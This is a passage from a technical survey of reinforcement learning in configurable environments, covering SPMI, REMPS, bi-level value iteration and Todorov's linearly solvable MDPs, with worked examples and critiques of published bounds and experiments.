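The first test was a learning game in which letters stand for numbers. In each of ten rounds, a teaching program presents a statement such as "A + C = 3", and the student assigns a number to each letter. A consistent answer earns 1 and an inconsistent one earns 0. The student can change the numbers only by a limited total amount from one answer to the next. For example, if there are two letters that can each be 0 or 1 and the limit is 1, a student who has just answered "0 and 0" cannot satisfy "A + B = 2". No student policy can avoid this failure, but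 the teaching program can prevent it by choosing statements that the student can satisfy given the previous answer.

The teacher's probabilities were unconstrained. The reward counts consistent answers, so nothing in the model discourages the teacher from repeating a statement that the student has already satisfied. The game therefore tests joint optimisation more than it models good teaching.

Metelli and colleagues compared SPMI with three other ways of ordering the updates: strict alternation between policy and model, all policy updates before any model updates, and all model updates before any policy updates. The table gives the number of steps each needed to converge, with runs cut off at 50,000 steps. Every statement involved at most two letters.

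| Letters | Highest number | Largest change | SPMI | Alternating | Policy first | Model first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 16,234 | 30,923 | 22,130 | 7,705 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2,839 | 5,678 | 2,839 | 12,973 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 20,345 | over 50,000 | 39,722 | 10,904 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 12,025 | over 50,000 | over 50,000 | 15,257 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 14,187 | 11,772 | over 50,000 | 12,183 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 15,410 | 22,707 | 31,122 | 14,257 |
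| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3,313 | 8,434 | 3,313 | 22,846 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2,945 | 5,891 | 2,945 | 18,090 |

In three of the settings, SPMI needed exactly as many steps as the policy-first order. These are the settings where the student can change enough numbers to satisfy any statement, so changing the teacher doesn't help, and SPMI in effect updates only the student. In two of them, alternation took twice as long, presumably because every second update went to a teacher that didn't need changing.

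Model-first learning beat SPMI in all four settings where the student could change the numbers by only one, and lost in all the others. Such a student depends more on the teacher, so it makes sense to adjust the teacher early. In the simplest setting, SPMI updated the policy first because that had the larger guaranteed gain at each step, and it took twice as many steps as model-first learning. Metelli and colleagues acknowledge that a method based on local information, like SPMI, need not be the fastest overall. But SPMI always finished before the cut-off, whereas alternation and policy-first learning each failed to finish in two settings.

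Joint learning ended with a higher return than learning only the policy or only the model in the two settings for which Metelli and colleagues plotted the comparison. They also found that the greedy choice of target oscillated and slowed learning, while the persistent rule did not.

### A car on a track

The second test was a simple driving problem on a grid. The state records the car's position and its speed in two directions, and the driver can speed up or slow down in either direction or do nothing. The only reward is 1 for reaching the finish within 20 steps, discounted by 0.9 per step, so a faster finish is worth more.

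The configurator could adjust the car's stability and engine boost. The car sometimes carried out a random action instead of the one the driver chose. One extreme model for stability made this less likely at high speed, and the other made it less likely at low speed. Engine boost improved performance but made a breakdown more likely, and a breakdown ended the run. The driver began by acting at random.

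On the first track, with only stability to adjust, the best setting was a mixture of the two extremes. SPMI moved to full high-speed stability early, used it to learn to drive, and later came back to the mixture. With the policy-first order, the agent learned to drive in the original car and then went straight to the best setting, ending with almost the same return as SPMI. Adjusting the car first worked badly, because a driver who rarely reaches the finish gives little indication of which car is better.

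On a second track, with engine boost included, the driver never finished and received no reward during a long early phase under all methods. SPMI got through this phase sooner and converged faster. The car it converged to had high-speed stability and an intermediate boost.

A mixture can outperform the vertex models it combines because the same configuration must be used for the whole track. Metelli and colleagues give an example in which two consecutive steps must both succeed to earn a reward. The success probabilities of the two steps are 0.9 and 0.1 under the first vertex model, and 0.1 and 0.9 under the second. Either model alone succeeds with probability 0.09, whereas an even mixture has probability 0.5 at each step and succeeds with probability 0.25. After the first step, however, the second model is better than the mixture, so no single configuration is best in every state, as with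 the shared door. A driver who could change the car between the two steps would succeed with probability 0.81.

A mixture is harder to interpret for a real vehicle. The average of two sets of transition probabilities describes a car that behaves at each step as if its wing were at one extreme or the other, chosen at random. A real car with its wing set halfway might behave quite differently.

### REMPS: continuous states and unknown models

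SPMI needs a finite number of states and full knowledge of how each configuration affects the transition probabilities. A racing car has continuous speeds and positions, and its engineers may know which parts they can adjust but not exactly what each adjustment does. *Reinforcement Learning in Configurable Continuous Environments* (Metelli, Ghelfi and Restelli, 2019) introduced Relative Entropy Model Policy Search (REMPS), an algorithm that has neither requirement.

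REMPS works with the frequencies of whole steps, where a step consists of a state, an action and a next state. Each round starts with a sample of steps, collected under the current policy and configuration. Let d be the distribution from which they come. The first phase, optimisation, looks for the distribution d' with the highest average reward among those close to d. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence,

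KL(d'‖d) = Σ d' log(d'/d),

which is zero if the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. It must not exceed a threshold κ. The permitted neighbourhood is called a trust region, because estimates made from the current samples are still reliable inside it.

In the solution, the new frequency of a step with reward r is proportional to its old frequency times exp(r/η), where η comes from an easy one-dimensional problem that depends on κ. If half of all steps earn 1 and half earn 0, a threshold of κ = 0.11 gives η = 1, and the share of rewarded steps rises from 50 to 73 per cent.

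Usually no available policy and configuration produce exactly these frequencies. The second phase, projection, looks for the pair that comes closest. Metelli and colleagues describe three ways of doing this:

- Match the frequencies of whole steps. This is the ideal, but it is rarely possible to compute.
- Match the probabilities of moving from state to state, with policy and model combined. This works for continuous states but needs a finite set of actions.
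- Match the policy and the model separately. This also works with continuous actions, and it is the least precise.

REPS, an older algorithm that learns only a policy, requires the new frequencies to be consistent with the transition model. Metelli and colleagues drop this condition from the optimisation phase because the model can now change. As a result, the weight of a step depends only on its own reward, so a step that earns nothing but leads to a reward later gets no extra weight. Matching whole frequencies can make up for this, since the agent must reach the rewarded states, but the two projections that need less computation treat each step separately. In a problem like the racetrack, where only the finish earns a reward, these two projections would have little information to learn from.

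REMPS also lacks SPMI's guarantee of steady improvement. Its guarantee instead limits the error of a single round, and this limit has two parts. One depends on how well the available policies and configurations can express the ideal frequencies, and more data does not reduce it. The other shrinks as the sample grows, but more slowly than the inverse fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes more than 16 times as many samples.

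If the effect of the configuration is unknown, REMPS first fits a model that predicts the next state from the state, the action and the configuration, using experience gathered under several configurations.

### Three tests of REMPS

The smallest test has two states and two actions, forward and back. The agent chooses how often to go forward, and the configurator chooses how often actions fail and have the opposite effect. The value has two peaks, and the path from the chosen starting point to the higher one passes through configurations that make the current policy worse. An ordinary gradient method climbed towards the lower peak. REMPS reached the higher one with κ at 0.01 or 0.1, but failed at 0.0001, where its steps were too short to escape the lower peak, and at 10, where the samples no longer gave reliable estimates. If κ is set well, REMPS can therefore get past some of the worse configurations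 that stop SPMI.

The second test was Cartpole, a standard problem in which a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole. The configurator set the force that pushes the cart. The reward included a penalty proportional to this force, although the framework itself has no penalty for the choice of configuration. With the exact model, REMPS and the gradient method performed about equally well, and the gradient method was faster but varied more between runs. With a model learned from data, the gradient method became unstable and REMPS did clearly better. The separate projection relied too heavily on the learned model and chose a worse force than the combined projection.

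The third test used TORCS, a car racing simulator with continuous steering, acceleration and braking. REMPS could adjust the angles of the front and rear wings and the balance between the front and rear brakes. The driving policy started as an imitation of an existing driving program, which also supplied the data for the learned model. Metelli and colleagues compared REMPS with REPS, which learned to drive but could not adjust the car. Over ten runs, REMPS reached a higher average reward and improved faster. This is good evidence that adjusting the car helps, even with only three settings. But it doesn't show that REMPS is the best way to choose those settings, because no other method in this test could adjust the car.

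### From safe steps to trained simulators

*Optimizing Empty Container Repositioning and Fleet Deployment via Configurable Semi-POMDPs* (2022) later applied the configurable MDP framework to shipping, with an agent and a configurator that cooperate.

Metelli (2024), in *Performance Improvement Bounds for Lipschitz Configurable Markov Decision Processes*, revisited the bounds behind SPMI. In continuous environments, the distance used in 2018 can exaggerate small changes. If a new tyre makes a car stop one centimetre further on, and both stopping points are certain, the two distributions do not overlap and the distance takes its largest value. Metelli replaced it with the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the outcomes are and so measures this change as one centimetre.

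The new bounds hold only if small differences do not grow too quickly from one step to the next. Specifically, γL_p(1 + L_π) must be below 1, where L_p limits how strongly the next state responds to a change in the current state or action, and L_π limits how strongly the policy responds to a change in the state. With γ = 0.9 and a policy that ignores the state, differences may grow by at most about 11 per cent per step. If the policy responds to the state, L_p must be smaller still. Many physical systems, such as a car close to skidding, would probably break this condition.

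A more recent approach uses simulators whose output is differentiable with respect to every setting. *Gradient-Based Co-Design of Systems and Reinforcement Learning Policies with Differentiable Simulators* (Anand, Shen and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of a design change into two parts. The direct part is the change in value with the policy held fixed, and the indirect part arises because a policy trained for the new design would behave differently.

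They show that the indirect part vanishes if the policy is already optimal and the design is chosen for the same objective as the policy, except for a cost that depends only on the design. This is the envelope theorem from economics, and it explains why P-ITERATION could hold the policy fixed while computing its gradient. The result holds only for very small changes to the design.

If the policy and the design have different objectives, the indirect part remains, and computing it requires knowing how the trained policy would shift as the design changes. Anand and colleagues compute this shift using the fact that a fully trained policy has a gradient of zero, which must remain true as the design changes. On simulated networks with many adjustable settings, their method consistently beat Bayesian optimisation and evolution strategies, two common methods that train a new policy for each design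 they try. However, their method follows a gradient, so it finds only a nearby local optimum, while the other two search more widely.

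## Actions that change the transition model as time goes on

A robot that can ask for different doors to be opened at different times has to plan these requests along with its own moves. One objection is that this needs no new theory, because if the state records which doors are open, asking for a door to be opened is an action like any other and the problem is an ordinary MDP.

### Putting the configuration into the state

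In the enlarged MDP, each state is a pair (s,θ) of an original state and a configuration. An ordinary action a moves the agent from (s,θ) to (s',θ) with probability P_θ(s'|s,a) and yields reward r(s,a). A model-changing action b moves it from (s,θ) to (s,θ') with probability Q(θ'|θ,b) and yields reward −C(θ,b), where C(θ,b) is the penalty for taking b in configuration θ. These probabilities depend only on the current pair and the action, and do not change over time, so the Markov assumption holds.

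*Automated Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2022) uses a simpler version of this construction for contextual MDPs, which are families of MDPs that share states and actions but have different transition probabilities and rewards in each context. The context stays fixed during a run, and including it in the state turns the family into one ordinary MDP.

In a special case, the agent can change the configuration only once, before it moves and before it learns where it will start. The best value it can reach is the maximum of J(θ) − C(θ), as in a counterfactual MDP. An agent that can also make changes later does at least as well, partly because delaying a change discounts its penalty. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 incurred in ten steps reduces the value today by only 0.35. If people open doors promptly, a robot should therefore wait until it reaches a distant door before asking someone to open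 it.

The drawback is again the number of states. The longest corridor that Silva and colleagues tested has 100 cells and up to 25 doors. Even if each door can only be open or shut, 25 doors give about 33.6 million configurations and 3.4 billion states.

But the 33.6 million configurations remain even when θ is left out of the state. If changes are possible only at the start, the enlarged MDP splits into 33.6 million separate MDPs with 100 states each, and an exhaustive search for the best world would have to solve all of them. P-ITERATION avoids this only because its search is local, so it may miss the best world.

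A planner can also search the enlarged problem selectively. *Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments* (2017) presents two methods for finding the best sequence of modifications to make to an environment before the agent starts work. One builds the modifications into the planning problem so that existing planning software can solve it. The other uses heuristic search over the possible modifications.

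### Why keep the agent and the configuration apart?

The mathematics is the same even if the robot can't open doors itself, which is the objection Silva and colleagues raise about theirs. The action can be asking someone to open the door, and Q can include the possibility that nobody comes.

Metelli and colleagues give a stronger version of this objection for cases where a supervisor controls the environment. A shop's customers don't decide where the shelves go, so a model that gave them this power would be wrong. When the agent does control the configuration, Metelli and colleagues raise two other objections. One is that in their framework, the environment is configured only once, at the beginning of an episode. The enlarged MDP can handle this by making the model-changing actions available only then.

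Their other objection is that an agent with configuration actions no longer learns a policy in the usual sense. It learns the probabilities of moving from state to state, which mix the effects of its behaviour with those of the environment. It is then hard to tell which of the two produced an improvement, to limit the configurations to feasible ones, or to recover the best policy and model afterwards. This is a good argument against letting the agent choose the next state directly. It is weaker against the pairs (s,θ), because the chosen θ can be read from the state and infeasible configurations can be left out of the state space.

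The equivalence implies that if there are finitely many states, actions and configurations, and the agent can observe the current configuration, then the Bellman equation holds for state-configuration pairs and some policy is best from every starting pair. But the problem may still be too large to solve. The equivalence also doesn't determine who can change the transition probabilities, or what to do when the agent can't see whether a change has worked. If there is a fixed budget, the state must also record how much is left.

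### A transition model as a state

Lu and colleagues keep the two kinds of action on separate levels. In one of their examples, a robot has to cross a fast river. It can move through the water and risk being swept away, or it can first place stepping stones. The current may carry a stone away, so the robot can't be sure how placing one will change the river.

The lower level is an ordinary MDP in which the robot moves through the river as it currently is. The upper level is another MDP whose states are the possible transition models of the lower level. A model-changing action b, such as placing a stone, changes the current model P to P' with probability Q(P'|P,b) and costs C(P,b). The robot takes one such action at the start of each episode, and the resulting model stays fixed until the next episode.

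The upper-level reward for taking b in P is

R(P,b) = Σ_P' Q(P'|P,b) J*(P') − C(P,b),

where J*(P') is the value of the best lower-level policy under P', averaged over the starting states. The upper level has its own discount factor, λ, which sets how much later episodes count.

Lu and colleagues say that most traditional MDP theory does not apply when the transition model can change. This is true of the lower-level states on their own, but the upper level of their model is an ordinary MDP. The upper level doesn't need to record the robot's position, because each episode's starting position is drawn anew from the same distribution. If the robot began each episode where the last one ended, the upper level would need the full pairs (s,θ), since the best place for a stone would depend on where the robot was.

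More levels are possible. In another of their examples, legislation changes the rules for a central bank, the bank's decisions change monetary policy, and monetary policy changes how the economy moves from one state to the next.

### Bi-level value iteration

The algorithm first estimates P and Q from recorded data, by counting how often each transition occurred. It then solves the lower level completely before it starts on the upper one:

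1. For each transition model P on the list, find the optimal values V by repeated substitution in the Bellman optimality equation, for a set number of rounds.
2. Record the policy that takes the maximising actions, and average V over the starting states to obtain J(P).
3. Guess a value W(P) for every model.
4. Replace each W(P) with max_b Σ_P' Q(P'|P,b) [J(P') + λW(P')], and repeat.
5. Return the model-changing action that attains the maximum for each P.

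Step 4, as printed, leaves out the price. To match the definition of the reward, it should subtract C(P,b) inside the maximum.

In the door example, suppose the robot runs the same errand repeatedly, always starting in A, with λ = 0.9. The value of one errand is −2.71 with the door shut and −1 with it open. Before each errand, the robot can request that the door be opened. Each request carries a penalty of c and succeeds with probability 0.5. Once open, the door stays open.

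With the door open, the value of all future errands is −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. With the door shut and no requests, it is −27.1. If the robot keeps asking until the door opens, the value W satisfies

W = −c + 0.5(−1 − 9) + 0.5(−2.71 + 0.9W),

which gives W = −(c + 6.355)/0.55. Asking is worthwhile for any c below 8.55, five times the gain of 1.71 from an open door on a single errand. At c = 10 the robot should leave the door alone, since asking lowers the value from −27.1 to −29.7. The printed update would still tell it to ask, because it ignores c.

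Bi-level value iteration also must go through every model on the list. This is easy for three or four models, but the corridor with 25 doors would again require 33.6 million lower-level solutions. Splitting the problem into levels makes each part smaller but does not reduce the number of configurations.

### How errors carry over to the upper level

The agent may not get exactly the model it chose, and it may estimate the resulting model imperfectly. Lu and colleagues measure both errors by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Let δ_c be the largest distance between the chosen model and the resulting one, and δ_g the largest distance between the resulting model and its estimate. They assume the errors are small enough that the agent still knows which model on the list it is dealing with.

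Their first bound concerns a single lower-level MDP. If r_max is the largest reward and V_max = r_max/(1−γ), then an estimation error of δ_g changes the value of any policy by at most

γ δ_g V_max / (1−γ).

The same limit applies to the difference between the optimal values. The proof requires nonnegative rewards. With γ = 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, an error of 0.01 can change a value by up to 0.9, and the highest possible value is 10.

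The second bound is on the resulting error in the upper-level reward. It correctly adds δ_c to δ_g, but also multiplies the result by ‖μ₀‖∞, the largest probability of any single starting state. With 100 equally likely starting states, this factor makes the bound 100 times smaller.

The factor should not be there. The upper-level reward depends on an average of the lower-level values over the starting states. If every value is wrong by 0.9, the average can be wrong by 0.9, however many states there are. Hölder's inequality, the standard tool for this step, gives a factor of ‖μ₀‖₁, which is 1 because it is the sum of the starting probabilities.

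The printed bound fails in a small example with 100 states, half with a reward of 1 and half with a reward of 0. Whatever the agent does, it lands in the rewarded half with probability p, and all states within each half are equally likely. With a uniform start and γ = 0.9, the value is J = 0.5 + 9p, so an error of 0.01 in p changes J by 0.09. The printed bound allows a change of only 0.009, while the bound without the extra factor allows 0.9.

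Lu, Hassibi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a set of conference slides from July 2026, state the second bound without the factor. They keep it in one term of the third bound, which limits the error in the upper-level value W. Without the factor there as well, the third bound becomes

[ γ(δ_g + δ_c)V_max/(1−γ) + 2ΔV_max + 2λΔW_max ] / (1−λ).

Here Δ is the largest error in the estimates of Q, and W_max is the largest upper-level reward divided by 1−λ. If γ and λ are both 0.9, the largest lower-level reward is 1, and changes are free, W is at most 100. With δ_g + δ_c = 0.01 and Δ = 0.01, the three terms contribute 9, 2 and 18, so an error of one per cent at each level can change W by up to 29.

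Most of this comes from Q, which is also the harder of the two to estimate because a 200-step episode provides 200 observations of the lower level but only one of the upper. The bound assumes a configuration policy fixed in advance. An agent that picks its policy using the faulty estimates could lose up to twice as much.

### Markets, poles and slippery floors

The first test of the bi-level method is a small trading problem. A trader holds either cash or an asset whose price is 90, 100 or 130, and can buy or sell at a fee of 1. Three transition models, "boom", "recession" and "stabilization", describe how the price moves. Before each episode the agent can lower, raise or keep the interest rate, which affects how likely each model is to come next. These actions cost between 0.05 and 0.5.

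Lu and colleagues report that, over 100 test episodes, the policy from bi-level value iteration earned more reward than either random rate changes or a baseline that drew each episode's model uniformly at random. It also came closest to an oracle that always has the best model.

The published settings are enough to calculate what each approach should earn in the long run, assuming that a trader who stays in cash earns nothing. The best lower-level values are 8.0 in the boom, 33.7 in the recession and 13.4 in the stable market. The recession is the most profitable because, despite its label, high prices last longest in that model. The best upper-level policy is to raise the rate every time.

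| How the model is chosen | Average value per episode, before costs |
|---|---|
| Always the best model (oracle) | 33.7 |
| Always raise the rate (best policy) | 19.3 |
| Draw a model uniformly at random | 18.4 |
| Always keep the rate | 17.3 |
| Change the rate at random | 16.4 |

The order agrees with the reported results, but the advantage over the uniform baseline is only about one point. Over 100 episodes, chance differences in which models come up can shift an average by more than that. The comparison with always keeping the rate is more informative because it measures what the agent gains by intervening, which is about 12 per cent. The gap to the oracle remains large because even raising the rate leads to the best model at most half the time. The best policy here is the same with or without the costs, so the missing term in the printed update would not have changed the result.

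The second test uses four versions of Cartpole, the pole-balancing problem. One is the standard version, and the other three double the cart's mass, the pole's mass and the pole's length, respectively. For each version, Lu and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action, for 400 episodes. Each of the upper level's four actions always switches to a particular version, with a penalty that grows exponentially with the size of the change. Value iteration then chose the switches, and returns improved. But since the switches always work and the versions do not drift, the agent has no reason to keep switching once it has reached a good version. The test therefore provides little evidence about planning a long series of uncertain changes.

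In the third test, the agent moves on a grid called Block-world and slips sideways with probability α. The upper level adjusts α, which Lu and colleagues divided into 1,000 values. They reversed the arrangement used in Cartpole, solving the lower level in advance by value iteration and training a DQN to choose α. The penalty for changing α is the expected value of exp(|α' − α|), where α' is the new slip probability. It ranges only from 1, when nothing changes, to 2.72, for the largest possible change. The test shows that a neural network can be used for the upper level when there are too many models for a short list, though here the models differ only in α.

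The 2026 slides add a robot arm called Reacher, which has to bring its fingertip close to a target. The upper level moves the target to make the task easier and incurs a penalty proportional to the square of the distance moved. This is only loosely a change to the transition model, since the arm obeys the same physics wherever the target is.

### Repairing a drifting model on a budget

Lu and colleagues also study a world that changes without the agent's help. A road deteriorates if nobody maintains it, for example, and a maintenance crew has to decide which repairs to make in which year. In each episode k, nature supplies a transition model P_k, and the agent adds a correction x_k. The aim is to maximise the total value over all episodes,

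Σ_k J(π_k, P_k + x_k), subject to Σ_k C(x_k) ≤ B,

where B is the budget. The agent knows all the models P_k when it plans, so this is a schedule of repairs for known damage. A correction also lasts for only one episode, because nature supplies the next model afresh. The episodes affect one another only through the shared budget.

The cost of a correction is the sum of β(exp(α|x_ij|) − 1) over all its entries, where x_ij is the change in the probability of moving from state i to state j, and the constants α and β set the scale. Many small changes therefore cost less than a few large ones with the same total. With α = 10 and β = 1, changing one probability by 0.2 costs 6.39, while changing two probabilities by 0.1 each costs 3.44 in total.

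The value depends on x_k through a matrix inverse, which makes the problem hard to solve exactly. Lu and colleagues replace it with a linear approximation for a fixed policy:

V(P^π + x) ≈ V + γ(I − γP^π)^(-1) x V.

This is P-ITERATION's gradient applied to every entry of the matrix at once. Each row of x must add up to zero, so any probability added to one state must be taken from another. For fixed policies, the resulting problem is convex, so standard software can solve it efficiently. Lu and colleagues suggest repeating the approximation around each new solution.

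As with the half-open door, such an approximation can greatly overstate the gain from a large change. The simplified problem also drops the requirement that every probability stay between 0 and 1. The steep penalty discourages large changes, but lowering a probability of 0.05 by just 0.06 makes it negative.

Lu and colleagues tested this method on a problem with three states, three actions and two episodes with different transition models, using budgets from 0.5 to 14. They report that the optimised corrections raised the average value by 84 per cent over the uncorrected baseline. Random corrections sometimes lowered it, for instance at budgets of 2 and 14.

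The 84 per cent improvement cannot be relative to the best uncorrected policies. The largest reward in the example is 40 and γ is 0.9, so no policy can have a value above 400 in any valid model. A simple policy of going to the third state and staying there already averages about 355 over the two uncorrected episodes, so corrections can improve on it by at most 13 per cent. Either the baseline used a much weaker policy, or the reported values come from the linear approximation or from corrections that produced invalid probabilities. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much a repair budget helps an agent that already plans well.

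### Changing the agent's memory

In a related problem, the adjustable transitions are between the agent's internal states. Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Adaptive Agent Design*, consider an agent in an environment where the next observation may depend on the whole past. Because the agent can't store everything, it keeps a limited set of internal states. It chooses the probabilities of moving between these states and a policy that selects actions based on the current one.

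As in the bi-level method, an outer problem selects the transition probabilities and an inner problem finds a policy for them. The inner problem uses soft Q-learning, which uses data collected earlier by another policy to learn the values of actions for a policy that keeps some randomness. Velicheti and colleagues prove that soft Q-learning converges, though the policy it produces may differ from the best one. For the outer problem, they analyse search methods, including Bayesian optimisation, that need only the measured performance of each design. The agent can redesign its memory on its own, but this changes only what it remembers, not the world's transition probabilities.

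## Choosing next-state probabilities directly, at a price set by KL divergence

In the linearly solvable MDPs of the control theorist Emanuel Todorov, the controller sets the next-state probabilities almost freely, and separately in every state. It incurs a penalty for departing from the probabilities that would apply without control. If the penalty is the KL divergence between the two, planning reduces to a set of linear equations. A set of doors, by contrast, can take only certain configurations, and the number of combinations makes the best one hard to find.

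### The price of steering

*Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) introduced the idea. An action such as "go left" matters only through the transition probabilities it produces, so *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) drops action labels and lets the controller specify the probabilities directly.

Let p(s'|s) be the passive dynamics, the probabilities of the next state without control. In each state the controller picks its own distribution u(s'|s) and pays

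q(s) + KL(u‖p),

where q(s) is the cost of being in state s. One can think of the KL term as a set of payments. If the process lands in s', the controller pays log(u/p), which is a refund when u is smaller than p, and the KL divergence is the expected payment. Making an outcome of probability p certain costs −log p, or 0.69 for an even chance.

The KL penalty favours states from which several routes lead to the goal. Where both available routes are equally good, the controller leaves the passive dynamics unchanged and the penalty is zero. In Todorov's example of a state with only one good route, steering incurs a penalty of 0.6.

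### From a minimum to a linear equation

Todorov counts costs instead of rewards, so v(s) is the expected total cost from state s under the best control, and smaller is better. There is no discounting, and a run ends when it reaches a terminal state. The Bellman equation is

v(s) = q(s) + min_u Σ_s' u(s'|s) [ log( u(s'|s) / p(s'|s) ) + v(s') ].

Now let z(s) = exp(−v(s)), which Todorov calls the desirability of s. Since v(s') = −log z(s'), the expression in brackets becomes log(u/(pz)). The products pz do not add up to 1, so let G(s) = Σ_s' p(s'|s) z(s') be their sum. The quantity to minimise is then

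KL(u ‖ pz/G) − log G(s).

Only the first term depends on u, and its smallest value is zero, when the two distributions agree. The best choice is therefore

u*(s'|s) = p(s'|s) z(s') / G(s).

What remains is v(s) = q(s) − log G(s), or

z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ_s' p(s'|s) z(s').

The equation no longer contains a minimum and is linear in z. Since z is known at the terminal states, solving one linear system gives its value at all the others. Todorov compares this to half a step of policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between solving such a system to evaluate a policy and improving the policy.

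The derivation relies on the choice being rectangular, meaning that picking u in one state doesn't restrict it in any other. The equation is also linear for problems with a fixed number of steps and for those that minimise average cost per step. With a discount factor γ, however, z(s') becomes z(s')^γ and the equation is no longer linear.

The sum in the linear equation is an average over the passive dynamics, so one can estimate z by watching the uncontrolled process. After each observed step from s to s', Todorov's Z-learning updates

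z(s) ← (1−η) z(s) + η exp(−q(s)) z(s'),

where η is a small learning rate. On a large grid it was faster than Q-learning, which has to learn a value for every action in every state. The test problems were linearly solvable by construction, so they favoured Z-learning. One can also average exp(−total state cost) over whole uncontrolled runs. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) uses sampled runs in this way to compute controls for problems with continuous states.

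### The same price paid by an opponent

Suppose that two next states are equally likely and lead to further costs of 0 and 4. Without intervention, the expected cost is 2. A controller that pays the KL price can reduce it to

−log( ½ + ½exp(−4) ) = 0.675.

The controller assigns probability 0.982 to the low-cost state. Of the total expected cost of 0.675, 0.603 is the KL cost of changing the transition probabilities and 0.072 comes from the remaining chance of reaching the high-cost state. Eliminating that chance would raise the total to 0.693, so the controller does not eliminate it.

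Now let an opponent choose u to make the cost as high as possible, and subtract the same price from its gain:

max_u [ Σ_s' u(s') v(s') − KL(u‖p) ] = log Σ_s' p(s') exp(v(s')).

The opponent puts probability 0.982 on the expensive state. This raises the expected cost to 3.928, and subtracting the price of 0.603 leaves 3.325. The best u is proportional to p·exp(−v) for the controller and to p·exp(v) for the opponent.

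The opponent's formula, log E[exp(v)], is also a standard way to express aversion to risk. By this measure, a certain cost of 3 is better than an even chance of 0 or 4, although the gamble has the lower average. A planner who uses this measure therefore makes the same choices as one who expects an opponent to change the probabilities subject to a KL penalty. Nature in a robust MDP also works against the agent, but a fixed uncertainty set limits its choices, rather than a KL penalty.

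Multiplying the KL divergence by a number λ makes intervention cheaper or dearer for both sides:

| Price factor λ | Net cost with a controller | Net cost with an opponent | Probability of the preferred state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.173 | 3.827 | almost 1 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 3.325 | 0.982 |
| 4 | 1.520 | 2.480 | 0.731 |
| 16 | 1.875 | 2.125 | 0.562 |

Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, put both players into one game. The controller chooses a distribution, and the adversary then replaces it with another, at a price of 1/α times the KL divergence between the two. The controller's own price is a Rényi divergence, a generalisation of KL that also depends on α. The cost under best play satisfies

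v(s) = q(s) + (1/(α−1)) log Σ_s' p(s'|s) exp( (α−1) v(s') ).

In the two-state example, the formula gives 0.675 as α approaches 0 and the adversary's penalty becomes prohibitively large. It gives the plain average, 2, as α approaches 1, and 3.325 at α = 2.

In *Linearly Solvable Markov Games*, Dvijotham and Todorov find that the players cancel each other out in a game of this last kind. The controller raises the probability of the low-cost state from 0.5 to 0.982, and the adversary moves it back. The controller's half of the solution can still be used without an adversary, and it looked much like the ordinary linearly solvable solution for a car that has to climb a hill.

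### Routers, repairs and pool pumps

Todorov (2009) tested the method on shortest paths through a 2003 map of the internet, with 190,914 routers and 609,066 links. The passive dynamics were a random walk, and each step outside the destination had a cost of ρ. When ρ is large, these costs are much larger than the KL cost of changing the transition probabilities, so v/ρ approaches the number of steps. With ρ = 40, rounding v/ρ down gave every path length correctly, and the method was about five times faster than dynamic programming adapted to the same task.

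But ρ can't be too large. The longest path had 15 steps, so the smallest z was below exp(−600), about 10^(−261), and a much larger ρ would make z too small for the computer to store. Todorov did not compare the method thoroughly with dedicated shortest-path algorithms. When all links count equally, as here, breadth-first search takes time proportional to the size of the map, so the method may not be faster than breadth-first search, even though it was faster than dynamic programming.

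A second test started from an ordinary MDP in which a machine has 100 levels of wear and its owner chooses one of ten levels of repair at each of 50 steps. Todorov solved for values of p and q that make the cost of every real action equal q plus the action's KL divergence from p. The linear equation then gives an ideal u, and the policy takes the real action nearest to it. This policy cost 0.9 per cent more than the best one, while a random policy cost 64 per cent more. There is no general bound on this error. The fitted p also no longer describes what happens without control, because it is chosen to make the costs match.

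The method fits swimming-pool pumps more naturally. In *Ancillary Service to the Grid Using Intelligent Deferrable Loads*, Meyn, Barooah and colleagues (2014) used simulations to test it as a way for pumps to help balance supply and demand on the power grid. A pump's state records whether it is on or off and for how long. The grid operator broadcasts one number, and each pump adjusts its switching probabilities in response, with a KL penalty for departing from its usual schedule. A running pump uses over a kilowatt, and Meyn and colleagues estimated the load from half of Florida's pumps at more than 500 megawatts.

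Choosing u freely is realistic here, because software can switch a pump on with any probability. The transitions that p rules out, such as going from one hour of running to five in a single step, really are impossible.

### Shut doors and precise motors

The same restriction is a serious drawback for planning changes to the world. When the door in the robot's grid is shut, p(G|A) = 0, so any u that lets the robot through has an infinite KL divergence, and u* gives the passage probability zero however desirable the goal is. If the robot had a one-in-a-hundred chance of slipping through, making the passage certain would give a KL divergence of 4.6. With a one-in-a-million chance, it would be 13.8. Todorov sees the restriction as an advantage because it keeps the controller from jumping straight to the goal. But it also rules out the change that helps the robot most, which Silva and colleagues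 can include at a finite configuration cost.

The KL controller also differs in that it incurs a KL penalty each time it steers the process out of a state, whereas a person opens the door once and it stays open for every later errand.

The price also doesn't depend on how much effort a change takes. Moving a probability from 0.5 to 0.982 costs 0.603 whether it means nudging a cup or rebuilding a road. The factor λ scales all prices equally, so it can't make rebuilding the road more expensive than nudging the cup. *Dynamical System Optimization* (Todorov, 2025) gives a condition under which an ordinary MDP with a deterministic policy is equivalent to a linearly solvable one: the cost of each action must equal a state cost plus the KL price of its transition probabilities. There is no reason to expect most tasks to satisfy this condition.

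In continuous problems, the KL penalty can be counterintuitive, since a robot with more precise motors incurs a larger penalty for the same movement. If the next position is normally distributed with variance σ², the penalty for shifting its mean by a distance m is m²/(2σ²). For a shift of half a unit, the penalty is 12.5 at a variance of 0.01 and 1,250 at a variance of 0.0001.

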